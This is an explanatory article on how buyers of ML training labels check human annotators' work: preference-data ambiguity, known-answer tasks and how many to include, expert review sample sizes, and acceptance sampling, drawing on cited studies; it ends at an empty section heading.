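# Checking the quality of human annotation: expert review, AI monitoring and known-answer tasks

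## What does it mean to check annotation quality?

Data annotation means labeling examples to train or test a machine learning system. The people who do this are called annotators, though papers also call them raters, labelers or crowd workers. Some are employees or specialists, and many are contractors hired through an online platform or a data vendor. Whoever pays for the labels usually cannot watch the annotators work and receives too many labels to re-read them all. Checking annotation quality means finding out, under those conditions, whether the labels are good enough to use.

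How hard it is to check annotation quality depends on the task. If an annotator must say whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, there is a correct label that doesn't depend on what that particular annotator says. This label is called the ground truth. When a task has a ground truth, the error rate is the share of labels that are wrong.

Now suppose the annotator is doing a preference comparison. They see a question to a chatbot about how to ask for a pay rise, with two replies, one short and blunt, the other longer and warmer, and must pick the better one. Two careful people can pick different replies without either making a mistake. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat this as a basic difference from image classification: a preference comparison typically has no "true label", because annotators may legitimately want different things.

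The two tasks are not perfectly distinct. A photograph can be too blurred to label with confidence, and one of two replies to an arithmetic question can be plainly wrong. Even then, a preference label is a relative judgment. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning reply is often only better than the alternative, not correct in any general sense. A model can still learn from the choice even if both replies are wrong.

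### How preference comparisons train a model

Developers collect these comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good reply, but most people can say which of two replies they like more. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first trains a reward model on the comparisons to score replies to prompts. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the comparisons directly, but both methods depend on the labels.

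Getting from choices to scores requires a rule that connects the two. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, r is the score, and ≻ means "beats". The chance that a person picks the first response is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of both scores. This chance depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

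This setup treats each label as a random draw from a population of people. If 70% of careful people prefer response A, then about three careful labels in ten will favour B. Those three are useful because they keep the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B modest (about 0.85) instead of huge, so a buyer who deleted every minority label as a mistake would make the data worse. When careful people split nearly evenly on a comparison, you can tell almost nothing from a single label about whether the annotator was paying attention.

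### Five reasons for a surprising label

When a buyer finds a label that looks wrong in a batch of comparisons, the annotator may have been careless. Liu and colleagues expect tired, unmonitored annotators to drift towards random answers that save effort, even without bad intent. They call the share of items that an annotator judges carefully the commitment level, η.

An annotator who tries hard but lacks skill can produce the same label. A person without medical training may read two answers about drug interactions closely and still choose the dangerous one, and more effort would not help much.

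The instructions may also have been unclear, so that a careful and able annotator answered a different question from the one the buyer meant. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of research on paid online work, cites studies that link clearer task descriptions to better performance. Preference data is especially prone to this problem. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of documents that five AI companies have published about training on such data, describes an example from InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same choice between two replies could therefore follow one instruction and break the other.

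Bad annotations can also come from fraud, when people want the payment without the work. They may click at random, copy from one another or agree on answers in advance. Fraud can look like carelessness in the data, but unlike most tired annotators, people who cheat have a reason to find out how the checks work and get round them.

Finally, the annotator may simply disagree with the buyer.

A buyer wants to eliminate carelessness, lack of skill and fraud, and can address all three by dealing with the annotator. Confusion about the instructions should also be eliminated, but by rewriting the instructions, since dismissing the annotator would be unfair and useless. Whether to eliminate real differences of opinion depends on what the buyer set out to collect. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) was meant to capture disagreement, so 3,603 annotators in the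 United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India were told to follow their own opinions and not an external rubric. The paper notes that "preference" collection often does use a rubric, and under a rubric an annotator who follows personal taste has made an error.

Developers differ on whether to select annotators for agreement. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI chose its InstructGPT annotators partly by how well their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers, which removed some differences of opinion before the work began. For the dataset behind its first Claude model, Anthropic mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not filter the workers by agreement.

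A label alone doesn't show whether an annotator made an error or holds a different opinion. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) treat differing labels as variation if annotators had valid reasons for them, and a label as an error if the reason for it was invalid. Annotators labelled how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from the other, and explained every label. In a second round, they judged whether each explanation supported its label. This is a sensible way to separate opinions from errors, but it adds a written explanation and a second judgment to every label, which is a lot of extra work for a dataset of several hundred thousand comparisons.

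### Validity and reliability

Survey researchers and psychologists have long dealt with the same difficulty, since the answer a person gives on a questionnaire is not always the truth about that person. They distinguish validity, which is measuring the right thing, from reliability, which is measuring it repeatably. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry this approach over to annotation. For a task with a ground truth they write

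Y = μ + β + ρ + σ

where Y is the label that an annotator gives to an item on one occasion and μ is the item's true label. The other terms are errors. β comes from the item, for example an ambiguous sentence or a poor image. ρ comes from the annotator's stable tendencies, such as missing expertise or a fixed bias. σ comes from the moment, and covers tiredness, distraction or a noisy room.

Their invented example shows why reliability and validity need to be distinguished. Two annotators must label claims as true, false or unverifiable, and each sees every claim twice. One claim, which is true, is that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The first annotator labels it true both times, and the second labels it false both times. The second annotator's labels for this claim are consistent but wrong, so they are reliable but not valid. On another claim, that Venus is closer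 to the Sun than Earth is, the second annotator answers "true" once and "false" once. Asking twice therefore reveals the error about Venus but not the one about vitamin D.

Reliability still matters, because two conflicting labels for the same claim cannot both be right. It is necessary and easy to test, but it is only weak evidence that annotators know the right answers.

Preference comparisons have no single true label μ, at least where tastes differ. Chew and colleagues allow for this with a version of the model in which the true label can vary between annotators. Validity then has to mean that the label records what the buyer asked for, which may be the annotator's own considered preference or the result of applying a rubric, depending on the project. A buyer who has not decided between these cannot define a valid label, even with good statistics.

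### Estimating, improving, and whom the estimate is about

Measuring the quality of labels is separate from improving it. Daniel and colleagues call the first quality assessment and the second quality assurance. *Users as Annotators* (2025) makes the same distinction for preference data, using the terms estimation and improvement, and counts retraining annotators and filtering out low-quality data as improvement. A buyer can do either without the other. Clearer guidelines may raise quality even if nobody measures it, and many measured problems stay in the dataset.

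It also matters whether the estimate is for a dataset or for a person. Suppose ten annotators label equal shares of a set of cat and dog photographs. Nine get 4% wrong, and the tenth guesses throughout and gets 50% wrong. The error rate of the whole set is 8.6%, the same as if all ten had each got 8.6% wrong. That figure may be enough for a buyer who only has to accept or reject the batch. But deciding whom to retrain, pay a bonus or let go requires a separate estimate for each annotator, based on only a tenth of the labels that the buyer checked.

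Several checks can measure annotation quality. A buyer can mix in known-answer tasks, whose answers the buyer has already recorded in an answer key. The buyer can also add attention checks, which tell the annotator what to select and so test reading rather than judgment. In expert review, a trusted person inspects a sample of the finished labels. An AI monitor is a model that flags doubtful labels or scores annotators. Inter-annotator agreement compares the labels different people gave the same item, while self-consistency compares the labels one person gave the same item on two occasions.

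### Why the finished model rarely reveals who labelled badly

All of these checks cost money, but labels are hard to judge just by training a model and seeing how it turns out. Noisy labels do tend to make a model worse, but a bad result is hard to trace back to them. Liu and colleagues point out that developers pool each annotator's labels with other annotators' labels, and often with AI-generated data, before training on the mixture. Developers then evaluate the model on dozens of measures. A disappointing score on one of them could come from any part of the mixture or from the training method.

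The size of the datasets makes this worse. Chalkidis puts the early preference datasets at roughly 50,000 to 200,000 comparisons and some later ones in the millions. An annotator who contributes 1,000 labels to a set of a million has supplied 0.1% of it. In principle, a developer could train the model with and without that person's labels and compare the results. But the difference would very probably be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs, and the developer would have to repeat the comparison for every annotator.

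Timing is also a problem. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth about $500,000, in which a vendor delivers preference data in weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer hopes to see the data improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. By then most of the labels have arrived, and a careless annotator may have been producing bad ones for a month.

### How little the laboratories disclose

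How AI companies check annotation quality in practice is mostly unknown. Chalkidis found a fair amount about hiring and screening in company documents from 2022 and 2023. In the projects that described a screening phase, candidates were tested on reading comprehension and their understanding of the guidelines, and their ratings on test cases had to agree with the development team's. Documents for later models said little or nothing about hiring and screening, and he calls the filtering of the data "very under-specified" throughout. His single-author working paper covers only what companies chose to publish, so it is evidence of what they disclose rather than of what checks they carry out.

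Lambert, who has bought human preference data, considers its collection one of the most opaque parts of the whole process, and as of 2026 knows of no open model whose makers have released all of this data and the methods used to collect it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers annually, gives an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though new indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall. It lists training data among the subjects on which companies disclose least.

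The most recent laboratory statement is Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2026), which the company prepared for the release of Claude Opus 5 in the European Union. It lists preference data in the training corpus but does not mention how anyone checks the labels, and the optional field for other information on data processing reads "Not applicable". The form mainly covers data sources, copyright and illegal content, so the omission is not a sign that Anthropic runs no checks. The system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, has a section on crowd workers. ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' published terms, reproduces a passage from that section that covers fair pay and safe workplaces but not label accuracy.

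Academic researchers are only somewhat more open. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. In an earlier test, the model had agreed with a human-made standard about as well as people agreed with one another. The papers frequently stated how many items the annotators labelled and how the researchers had recruited them, but often left out whether the annotators were trained, how the researchers settled disagreements, and what level of agreement the annotators reached.

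## How do known-answer tasks work, and how many are needed?

The most direct way to check whether annotators are doing the work is to slip in items whose answers the buyer already knows. reCAPTCHA, a website test that asked visitors to type distorted words to prove they were human, worked this way. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013) describes it as a particularly simple case, in which each visitor answered one item with a known answer and one without, and the first answer helped to decide how much weight to give the second.

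By 2010 buyers were using the same idea in paid annotation. In *Creating Speech and Language Data With Amazon's Mechanical Turk*, Callison-Burch and Dredze (2010) report on a workshop that gave research teams $100 each to spend on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. They advise buyers to include a few known-answer tasks in every job, especially if the job only involves clicking buttons. They also praise CrowdFlower, a company whose software already let buyers enter known answers and showed annotators a running score.

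### From the answer key to the consequences

The buyer starts by building the answer key. For photographs of cats and dogs, two or three trusted people could label a few hundred, and the buyer could keep those on which they all agree. Some answers in the key can still be wrong, and annotators who label those photographs correctly will be marked as mistaken.

Writing an answer key by hand is slow, and annotators who see the same few items repeatedly learn to recognise them. In 2011 Oleson and colleagues proposed generating known-answer tasks by program instead. Suppose annotators have to check business listings. A program can take a verified listing and change one digit of the telephone number. The right answer is then "wrong number", and the program can make thousands more tasks like it. According to the summary of the Oleson study in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How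 Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021), generated items let a buyer include a larger share of known-answer tasks and get high-quality data without higher costs. However, generated tasks only test for the errors that somebody thought to put in, so an annotator who reliably spots altered digits may still miss a business that has closed.

The buyer then mixes the known-answer tasks with ordinary ones, so that annotators can't tell which are which. Many buyers also set an entry test. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes a Mechanical Turk project that used both. Annotators judged how well products matched a shopper's search. They first had to get through 20 training items, and 116 of the 149 who tried did. They then saw five known-answer tasks for every 20 search results. When a candidate fails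 an entry test, the buyer has no labels to discard, but only the later tasks can catch someone who stops trying after passing.

An annotator's score is the share of known-answer tasks on which their label matches the key. People sometimes call this "consistency", which is confusing because the word has two other uses. Daniel and colleagues found that crowdsourcing research commonly uses it for the similarity between different people's answers to the same item. It can also mean self-consistency, which differs from accuracy because a person can give the same wrong answer every time.

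Next the buyer needs a pass mark. Hettiachchi and colleagues based theirs on the scores in an earlier round without tests, and suggest that other buyers could run a pilot or base the mark on the quality the project needs. Published studies offer little guidance on what mark to use. *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments and a Checklist* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier reviews that found most papers left out details such as the criteria for rejecting work.

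When an annotator scores below the pass mark, the buyer can warn them, train them, exclude them or give their labels less weight. Le and colleagues explained each mistake as it happened, warned annotators whose accuracy was too low, and blocked those who did not improve. Exclusion is expensive. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* that it typically means throwing away all of the person's answers, so other annotators have to redo the same items. Excluding an annotator with 75% accuracy after 400 labels discards about 300 correct ones.

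Reweighting avoids this waste, but only works if several people label each item. Suppose the annotators choose between two answers that are equally likely beforehand, and make their mistakes independently. The best weight for an annotator with accuracy p is then log(p/(1 − p)). This gives a weight of about 2.2 to someone who is right 90% of the time, 1.1 to someone who is right 75% of the time, and zero to someone who guesses at random. Two annotators at 75% therefore have the same combined weight as one at 90%. Le and colleagues cite a study of movie ratings in which weighting people by their error rates on known-answer tasks raised accuracy from 95% to 99.8%.

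### What a pass mark can detect

Suppose a buyer gives each annotator 20 known-answer tasks with two options each, and requires 16 correct answers. If the annotator gets each task right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(20, j) pʲ (1 − p)²⁰⁻ʲ, summed over j = 16, 17, 18, 19, 20

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose which j tasks the annotator gets right. For a coin-flipper, every pattern of right and wrong answers is equally likely, so it's enough to count patterns. There are 1,048,576 of them, and 6,196 contain at least 16 right answers, so the chance of passing is about 0.006. An annotator who is right 90% of the time passes with a probability of about 0.96. But one who is right only 75% of the time still passes with a probability of about 0.41.

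The same formula gives the chance of passing under stricter or longer tests:

| Annotator's accuracy | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 84 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006 | 0.0002 | below 0.0001 |
| 75% | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.98 |

Short tests easily catch guessers but often miss mediocre annotators, because luck has a large effect on a score out of 20. For someone with a true accuracy of 75%, the standard deviation of the score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, so a score of 80% is only half a standard deviation above their average. Raising the pass mark to 18 removes most annotators with 75% accuracy but also fails about a third of those with 90%. A test of 100 tasks separates the two groups well, but it would take up a quarter of the work of someone who gives 400 labels.

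The buyer should also expect some of the people who fail to be good annotators. Suppose that out of 100 annotators, 80 are right 90% of the time, 15 are right 75% of the time, and five guess. With a pass mark of 16 out of 20, about 17 will fail on average. These will usually be all five guessers, about nine of the mediocre annotators, and three or four of the good ones. About one in five of those excluded is therefore a good annotator, and about six mediocre annotators remain.

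Testing annotators repeatedly helps if the buyer adds each person's scores together. Excluding anyone who fails any of five 20-task tests removes nearly all annotators who are 75% accurate, but also about a fifth of those who are 90% accurate. If the buyer instead pools the same 100 answers and requires 84 correct, only 2% of the 90% accurate annotators fail.

### The square-root rule

Every known-answer task takes up time that the annotator could have spent on an ordinary one. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler asked how many a buyer should include when each annotator gives a fixed number of labels. They studied estimates of quantities such as prices, where several annotators estimate each item and the buyer combines their answers. In their simplest model,

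x = μ + b + ξ

where x is an annotator's estimate, μ is the true value, b is the annotator's bias (a steady tendency to go too high or too low), and ξ is random noise with variance σ².

The buyer averages the annotator's errors on k known-answer tasks to estimate the bias, and subtracts it from the annotator's other estimates. If r annotators estimate each ordinary item, the average of their corrected estimates has an expected squared error of

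(σ²/r)(1 + 1/k)

The first factor is the usual noise in an average of r numbers. The 1/k comes from uncertainty about the biases, which shrinks as the number of known-answer tasks grows. But adding known-answer tasks also reduces r. If each annotator gives ℓ labels, only ℓ − k go to ordinary items, so r is proportional to ℓ − k. The buyer therefore has to choose k to minimize (1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k). Setting the derivative to zero gives k² + 2k = ℓ, so k = √(ℓ + 1) − 1, which is close to √ℓ.

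Someone who gives 400 labels should therefore get about 20 known-answer tasks (the best whole number is 19) and 380 ordinary ones. The share of known-answer tasks falls as the job gets longer, from about 10 in 100 labels to about 100 in 10,000.

The number of known-answer tasks doesn't have to be exact. With 400 labels, the formula gives an expected error only 2% higher for 10 known-answer tasks than for 20, and 3% higher for 40. Using just one, or as many as 200, raises the error by about 80%. The best number is higher if some annotators are noisier than others. It is √(2ℓ), or about 28 tasks for 400 labels, if they have no bias, and √(3ℓ), or about 35, if they also differ in bias.

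Twenty tasks can be enough here, even though they're too few to tell an annotator who is right 75% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time. The rule is meant to minimise the error in the combined answers, where the other annotators reduce the effect of a mistake in one annotator's estimated bias. A buyer deciding whether to dismiss a particular person needs more evidence than the rule provides. The proof also assumes that the true values and the annotators' characteristics are continuous quantities, so for labels such as "cat" and "dog" the square root is only a rule of thumb.

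The buyer needs fewer known-answer tasks if the ordinary labels also count towards each annotator's score. In joint estimation, a statistical model estimates both the true values and the annotators' biases. For example, if someone keeps giving higher prices than other people do for the same products, this is evidence of bias even if nobody knows the real prices. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler derived that the best number of known-answer tasks is then about ℓ/√n, where ℓ is the number of labels per annotator and n is the number of ordinary items, assuming that items are assigned at random and there are as many annotators as items. With 400 labels per annotator and 10,000 ordinary items, the formula gives four. The buyer still needs some known answers, because comparing annotators with one another won't reveal a bias they all share, such as everyone guessing equally low.

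Joint estimation can perform badly if the statistical model is wrong. In one simulation, the annotators had biases but the model assumed they had none. The best number of known-answer tasks for joint estimation rose to nearly half of all labels, and the results were still worse than those from scoring annotators on known answers alone.

Two real datasets show why a buyer may not know which model to choose. In one, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, and all tended to guess too low. In the other, 386 people predicted the point difference in 245 American football games. They had no common bias, but some were noisier than others. A model that allowed only for bias worked better on the prices, while one that allowed only for differences in noise worked better on the football. Unless a buyer has good reason to trust a particular model, it's safer to score annotators on known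 answers alone and use the square-root rule. The rule also did fairly well with the bias-only model: the number it gave was the best number of known-answer tasks for the football games and somewhat too low for the prices, but the shortfall added little error.

### Choosing the items

These calculations assume that annotators are as accurate on the known-answer tasks as on the rest of their work. Whether they are depends on the items.

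A good known-answer task has an answer that the buyer could defend to an annotator who disputes it. Hettiachchi and colleagues, who asked annotators to draw boxes around human faces, left out images with statues or cartoon characters because it was debatable whether those counted. But leaving out everything debatable makes the test easier than the job, and they also recommend that known-answer tasks cover edge cases. One solution is to settle the edge cases in the instructions first, for example by specifying that a statue is not a human face. A picture of a statue then has a defensible answer.

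Known-answer items should also be as difficult as the ordinary work. When annotators were not tested, the accuracy of their face boxes fell as the number of faces in an image rose from one to 14, so a test made up of portraits would have overestimated their accuracy on crowds. The items must look ordinary too. If most of the photographs in a job are blurry and the known-answer ones come from a professional library, annotators will soon work out which ones are tests. They may also identify hidden items by discussing the work with one another.

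A test of randomly chosen items can miss annotators who do badly on rare classes. Ipeirotis (2011), in *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, describes an annotator who gave websites film-style ratings and marked almost all of them G, for general audiences. This person labelled 99.9% of the G sites correctly, but under 1% of the X sites. If 90% of the sites are G and the rest are X, the annotator's overall accuracy is about 90%, and they will pass a test of 20 randomly chosen sites as often as a careful annotator with the same accuracy. Yet their labels are useless to an advertiser who wants to avoid pornography. On a test with ten G sites and ten X sites, the same person would get about ten right and fail.

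The mix of answers in known-answer tasks can also change how people label other tasks, at least when they learn the correct answers as they work. Le and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 255 people to five versions of their search project, all run at the same time. Of the search results used to measure accuracy, 82.67% were "Not Matching", meaning that the product was related to the search but not what the shopper most likely wanted. The share of "Not Matching" among the known-answer tasks ranged from 8% to 84% across the versions.

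Individual annotators' accuracy ranged from 69%, in the version with the fewest "Not Matching" items, to 79%, in the version whose known-answer tasks came closest to the real mix of answers. This suggests that copying the real mix helps, although some of the gain could come from annotators learning which answer to expect. Someone who always answered "Not Matching" would have been right 82.67% of the time, more often than the average annotator in any version.

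Le and colleagues also collected five judgments for each search result and took the majority answer. This answer was most accurate with the most even mix of known-answer tasks, 47% "Not Matching" and 45% "Matching". It was right 87.67% of the time, compared with 85% for the version closest to the real mix. This is probably because annotators who expect "Not Matching" all overlook the same exceptions, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. Le and colleagues' recommendation of an even mix is plausible, but the evidence is thin. They ran each mix only once, between 17 and 37 people passed the training in each version, and they did not test whether a gap of under three points could be chance.

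A buyer can use an even mix of classes and still estimate an annotator's accuracy on ordinary work by scoring each class separately, then averaging the scores according to how common each class is in that work. The annotator who marks everything G would score nearly 100% on G, about 1% on X and about 90% overall, so the buyer can see which class the annotator gets wrong. But each class needs enough items of its own. Ten X sites are enough to identify an annotator who never recognises them, but not to tell whether an annotator catches 75% of them or 90%.

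### Showing annotators the right answers

In many projects the known-answer tasks stay secret and only the buyer sees the results. Other projects use what researchers call "visible gold". Annotators still don't know in advance which items are tests, but after submitting one they see the right answer and how far off they were. CrowdFlower's running score and the explanations that Le and colleagues gave are examples of this approach.

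Hettiachchi and colleagues studied this on Mechanical Turk with 140 images, ten for each number of faces from one to 14. They scored each annotator's box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face scored zero. Without any intervention, the average score was 73.7 out of 100.

They first tried several other ways to raise quality, but none beat this baseline. Paying in proportion to the number of faces gave 69.1, and paying a bonus afterwards for each correct box gave 59.5. When each annotator built on the work of the one before, the average fell to 55.6. Splitting images into small jobs of up to three faces gave 67.5 or 71.7, depending on how the researchers first located the faces. Visible known-answer tasks, one for every four ordinary tasks, gave 75.5, a small improvement over the baseline but the only significant one.

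The timing of the tests made little difference to average quality, which was 75.5 when all the tests came at the start and 75.7 when there were many at the start, tapering off later. Timing did seem to affect how quality changed during the job. Quality declined when there were no tests or when they all came at the start, and it held steady when tests continued. Tapering also reduces the number of tests a person sees in 100 tasks from 20 to 11. Offering a bonus for good scores worked no better than warning people about bad ones.

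A more elaborate version raised the average to 79.3. Anyone who failed a test got another one immediately, and three failures in a row could lead to a block. Annotators earned bonuses for good scores and saw their current accuracy and pay tier in a banner. The researchers introduced these features together, so we can't tell from the experiment which one raised the average. It's also unclear how much people learned from the feedback. In the simpler versions the researchers blocked nobody, but many annotators left after a few tasks, so part of the improvement may come from weaker annotators giving up.

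Annotators can also use browser plugins to flag visible tests, so that other people recognise them before answering. But an annotator who sees the buyer's answer can object to it. With hidden tests, annotators who lose marks because of a mistake in the answer key never find out, so they can't tell the buyer.

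## How many labels must an expert review, and who checks the expert?

Expert review checks annotators' ordinary work, while known-answer tasks only show how they perform on items that the buyer chose in advance. There are no hidden tests for annotators to spot, and the expert may find mistakes that nobody thought to test for. The method suits tasks with correct answers, since an expert who reviews preference comparisons may disagree with a label simply because they prefer the other response.

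Experts can rarely re-read everything, so the buyer has to decide how many labels are enough.

### Estimating the error rate from a sample

If a buyer picks 50 labels at random and the expert finds two mistakes, the estimated error rate is 4%, but a different 50 could easily have contained no mistakes, or four. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends reporting an exact confidence interval, which excludes only error rates that would make the result very surprising.

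If an expert finds two mistakes in 50 labels, the 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from roughly 0.5% to 14%, or from one label in 200 to one in seven. If the true rate were 0.5%, the expert would find two or more mistakes only about 2.5% of the time. If it were 13.7%, the expert would find two or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

Many textbooks teach a quicker formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed error rate and n is the number of labels reviewed. Here it gives an interval from −1.4% to 9.4%, though an error rate can't be negative. If the expert finds no mistakes, it gives 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is certain to be zero. Klie and colleagues strongly advise against this formula because it works badly at the low error rates buyers hope for.

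An expert must review at least 59 labels without finding a mistake before the buyer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. If 5% of labels were wrong, the chance that n reviewed labels were all correct would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the expert must find no mistakes in 299 labels.

These figures treat the batch as endless. In practice the expert doesn't review the same label twice, which statisticians call sampling without replacement. If a batch of N labels contains M wrong ones, the chance of finding exactly x mistakes among n reviewed labels is

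P(X = x) = C(M, x) · C(N − M, n − x) / C(N, n)

With this formula, 57 flawless labels are enough for a batch of 1,000, and 45 for a batch of 100. The simpler calculation is close enough when the sample is less than about a tenth of the batch.

A precise estimate requires reviewing more labels. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) calculate that for a batch of 1,000 labels with a true error rate of 5%, reviewing 100 labels leaves a margin of about four percentage points either way, and reviewing 200 leaves 2.75 points. Their paper, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, suggests reviewing at least 500 labels, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. At the same error rate, reviewing 500 labels reduces the margin to about two points.

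Estimates for individual annotators are much rougher. If ten people each made 50 of the 500 labels, two mistakes by one of them again mean an error rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14%.

The sample also has to be random. If the expert reviews only doubtful labels, such as those flagged by an algorithm, they will find more mistakes per hour, but the buyer can't use those mistakes to calculate the error rate of the whole set. Labels that tend to be wrong together should be sampled as one unit. For example, if annotators draw boxes around objects in photographs, one confusing photograph can produce several bad boxes, so it's better to sample whole photographs than individual boxes.

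### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Often the buyer only needs to decide whether to accept a batch of labels, not to know its error rate. For this decision, Klie and colleagues propose acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing that the US military originally used to check equipment on delivery.

The buyer first chooses an acceptable error rate, p_a, and a higher, unacceptable one, p_r. The buyer then sets two risks. The producer's risk, α, is the largest tolerable chance of rejecting a batch whose error rate is p_a. The consumer's risk, β, is the largest tolerable chance of accepting a batch whose error rate is p_r.

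In single sampling, the expert reviews n labels, and the buyer accepts the batch if at most c of them are wrong. The buyer needs values of n and c for which

P(X ≤ c) ≥ 1 − α if the error rate is p_a
P(X ≤ c) ≤ β if the error rate is p_r

where X is the number of wrong labels in the sample. Klie and colleagues' strict standard has p_a = 1%, p_r = 3%, α = 1% and β = 10%. For a batch of 1,000, they give a plan in which the expert reviews 428 labels and the buyer accepts up to eight mistakes. Under this plan, a batch with ten wrong labels fails only about 0.3% of the time, and a batch with 30 wrong labels passes about 5% of the time. A batch with 20 wrong labels passes about half the time. A buyer who uses the plan must be content with either verdict for error rates between 1% and 3%, a range known as the indifference zone.

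Under the same standard, double sampling starts with a smaller sample of 298 labels for the expert to review. The buyer accepts the batch if at most four are wrong and rejects it if more than 11 are wrong. If five to 11 are wrong, the expert reviews another 298, and the buyer rejects the batch if the two samples together contain more than 11 mistakes. The expert can stop the second sample early if the combined count reaches 12.

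In sequential sampling, the buyer decides after each label whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue. For large batches, the standard rule uses a running score. Under the relaxed standard in the same paper, with p_a = 2%, p_r = 5%, α = 5% and β = 20%, each wrong label adds log(0.05/0.02), or about 0.92, because mistakes are more common in a bad batch. Each correct label subtracts log(0.98/0.95), or about 0.03. The buyer rejects the batch when the score reaches log((1 − β)/α), which is 2.77, and accepts it when the score falls to log(β/(1 − α)), which is −1.56. The buyer can therefore accept the batch if the first 51 labels are all correct, or reject it if four of the first 32 are wrong.

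The score can stay between these limits for a long time if the true error rate is in the indifference zone. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend capping the review at the number of labels single sampling would need. If there's no verdict by then, the buyer applies the single-sampling plan's limit.

The chance that an accepted batch is bad depends on how many bad batches arrive as well as on β, so it shouldn't be confused with β itself. Suppose β is 10% and the buyer receives 100 batches, ten at the unacceptable rate and the rest good. About one bad batch is accepted, along with nearly all of the 90 good ones, so about 1% of accepted batches are bad. If 90 of the 100 are bad, about nine of them are accepted along with the ten good ones, so nearly half of the accepted batches are bad.

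Klie and colleagues report that acceptance sampling can cut the number of labels reviewed by up to 50% compared with estimating the error rate. They derived this for batches of 1,000, and then simulated reviews of two public datasets whose errors other researchers had already counted. In CoNLL 2003, where annotators marked names in news text, 6.42% of sentences contained a mistake. In IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, the error rate was 2.01%. The table shows how many items an expert would have to review on average:

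| Method | CoNLL, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, strict | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | 803 | 288 | 992 | 260 |
| Single sampling | 585 | 278 | 682 | 305 |
| Double sampling, stopping early | 361 | 185 | 683 | 348 |
| Sequential sampling, capped | 92 | 98 | 462 | 155 |

The saving is largest for CoNLL, because its error rate is so far above both unacceptable rates that a short review is enough to show it. Under the strict standard, capped sequential sampling needs 89% fewer items than a confidence interval for CoNLL and 53% fewer for IMDB. Under the relaxed standard, it needs 40% fewer for IMDB, while single and double sampling need more items than the confidence interval. Without the cap, sequential sampling would need an average of 620 items for IMDB under the relaxed standard.

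These savings also depend on how precise an estimate the buyer would otherwise want. Klie and colleagues assumed a margin of one percentage point for the strict standard and two for the relaxed one, and they calculated the interval sample sizes in the table as if the true error rate were p_a. If the buyer plans for p_r instead, the intervals need between 1.5 and 2 times as many items, so acceptance sampling saves even more. A buyer who needs only a rougher estimate would save less. Acceptance sampling only shows whether to accept or reject the dataset, so it's the wrong choice for someone who wants to publish the dataset's error rate.

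### How often projects review their labels

To see how researchers check labels in practice, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. In 298 of them, people labelled or wrote the text. Of those 298, 41% mentioned a step in which someone validated the annotations, 18% reported an error rate, and only 9% used known-answer tasks. The researchers rated quality management as subpar in about 30% of the papers, which usually meant that the papers described no checks.

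Even the papers that reported error rates rarely had precise ones. Half of the samples contained 200 items or fewer, and many researchers chose round numbers such as 100 or 200. None of the papers justified its sample size statistically. The median reported error rate was 6%.

The real situation is probably worse, because the survey covered fairly popular datasets from leading conferences, but some researchers may have run checks they didn't report. The survey also depended on one expert, its first author, who labelled all the papers alone and went over them several times. Nobody knows how often a second person would have given different ratings.

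### When the expert is wrong

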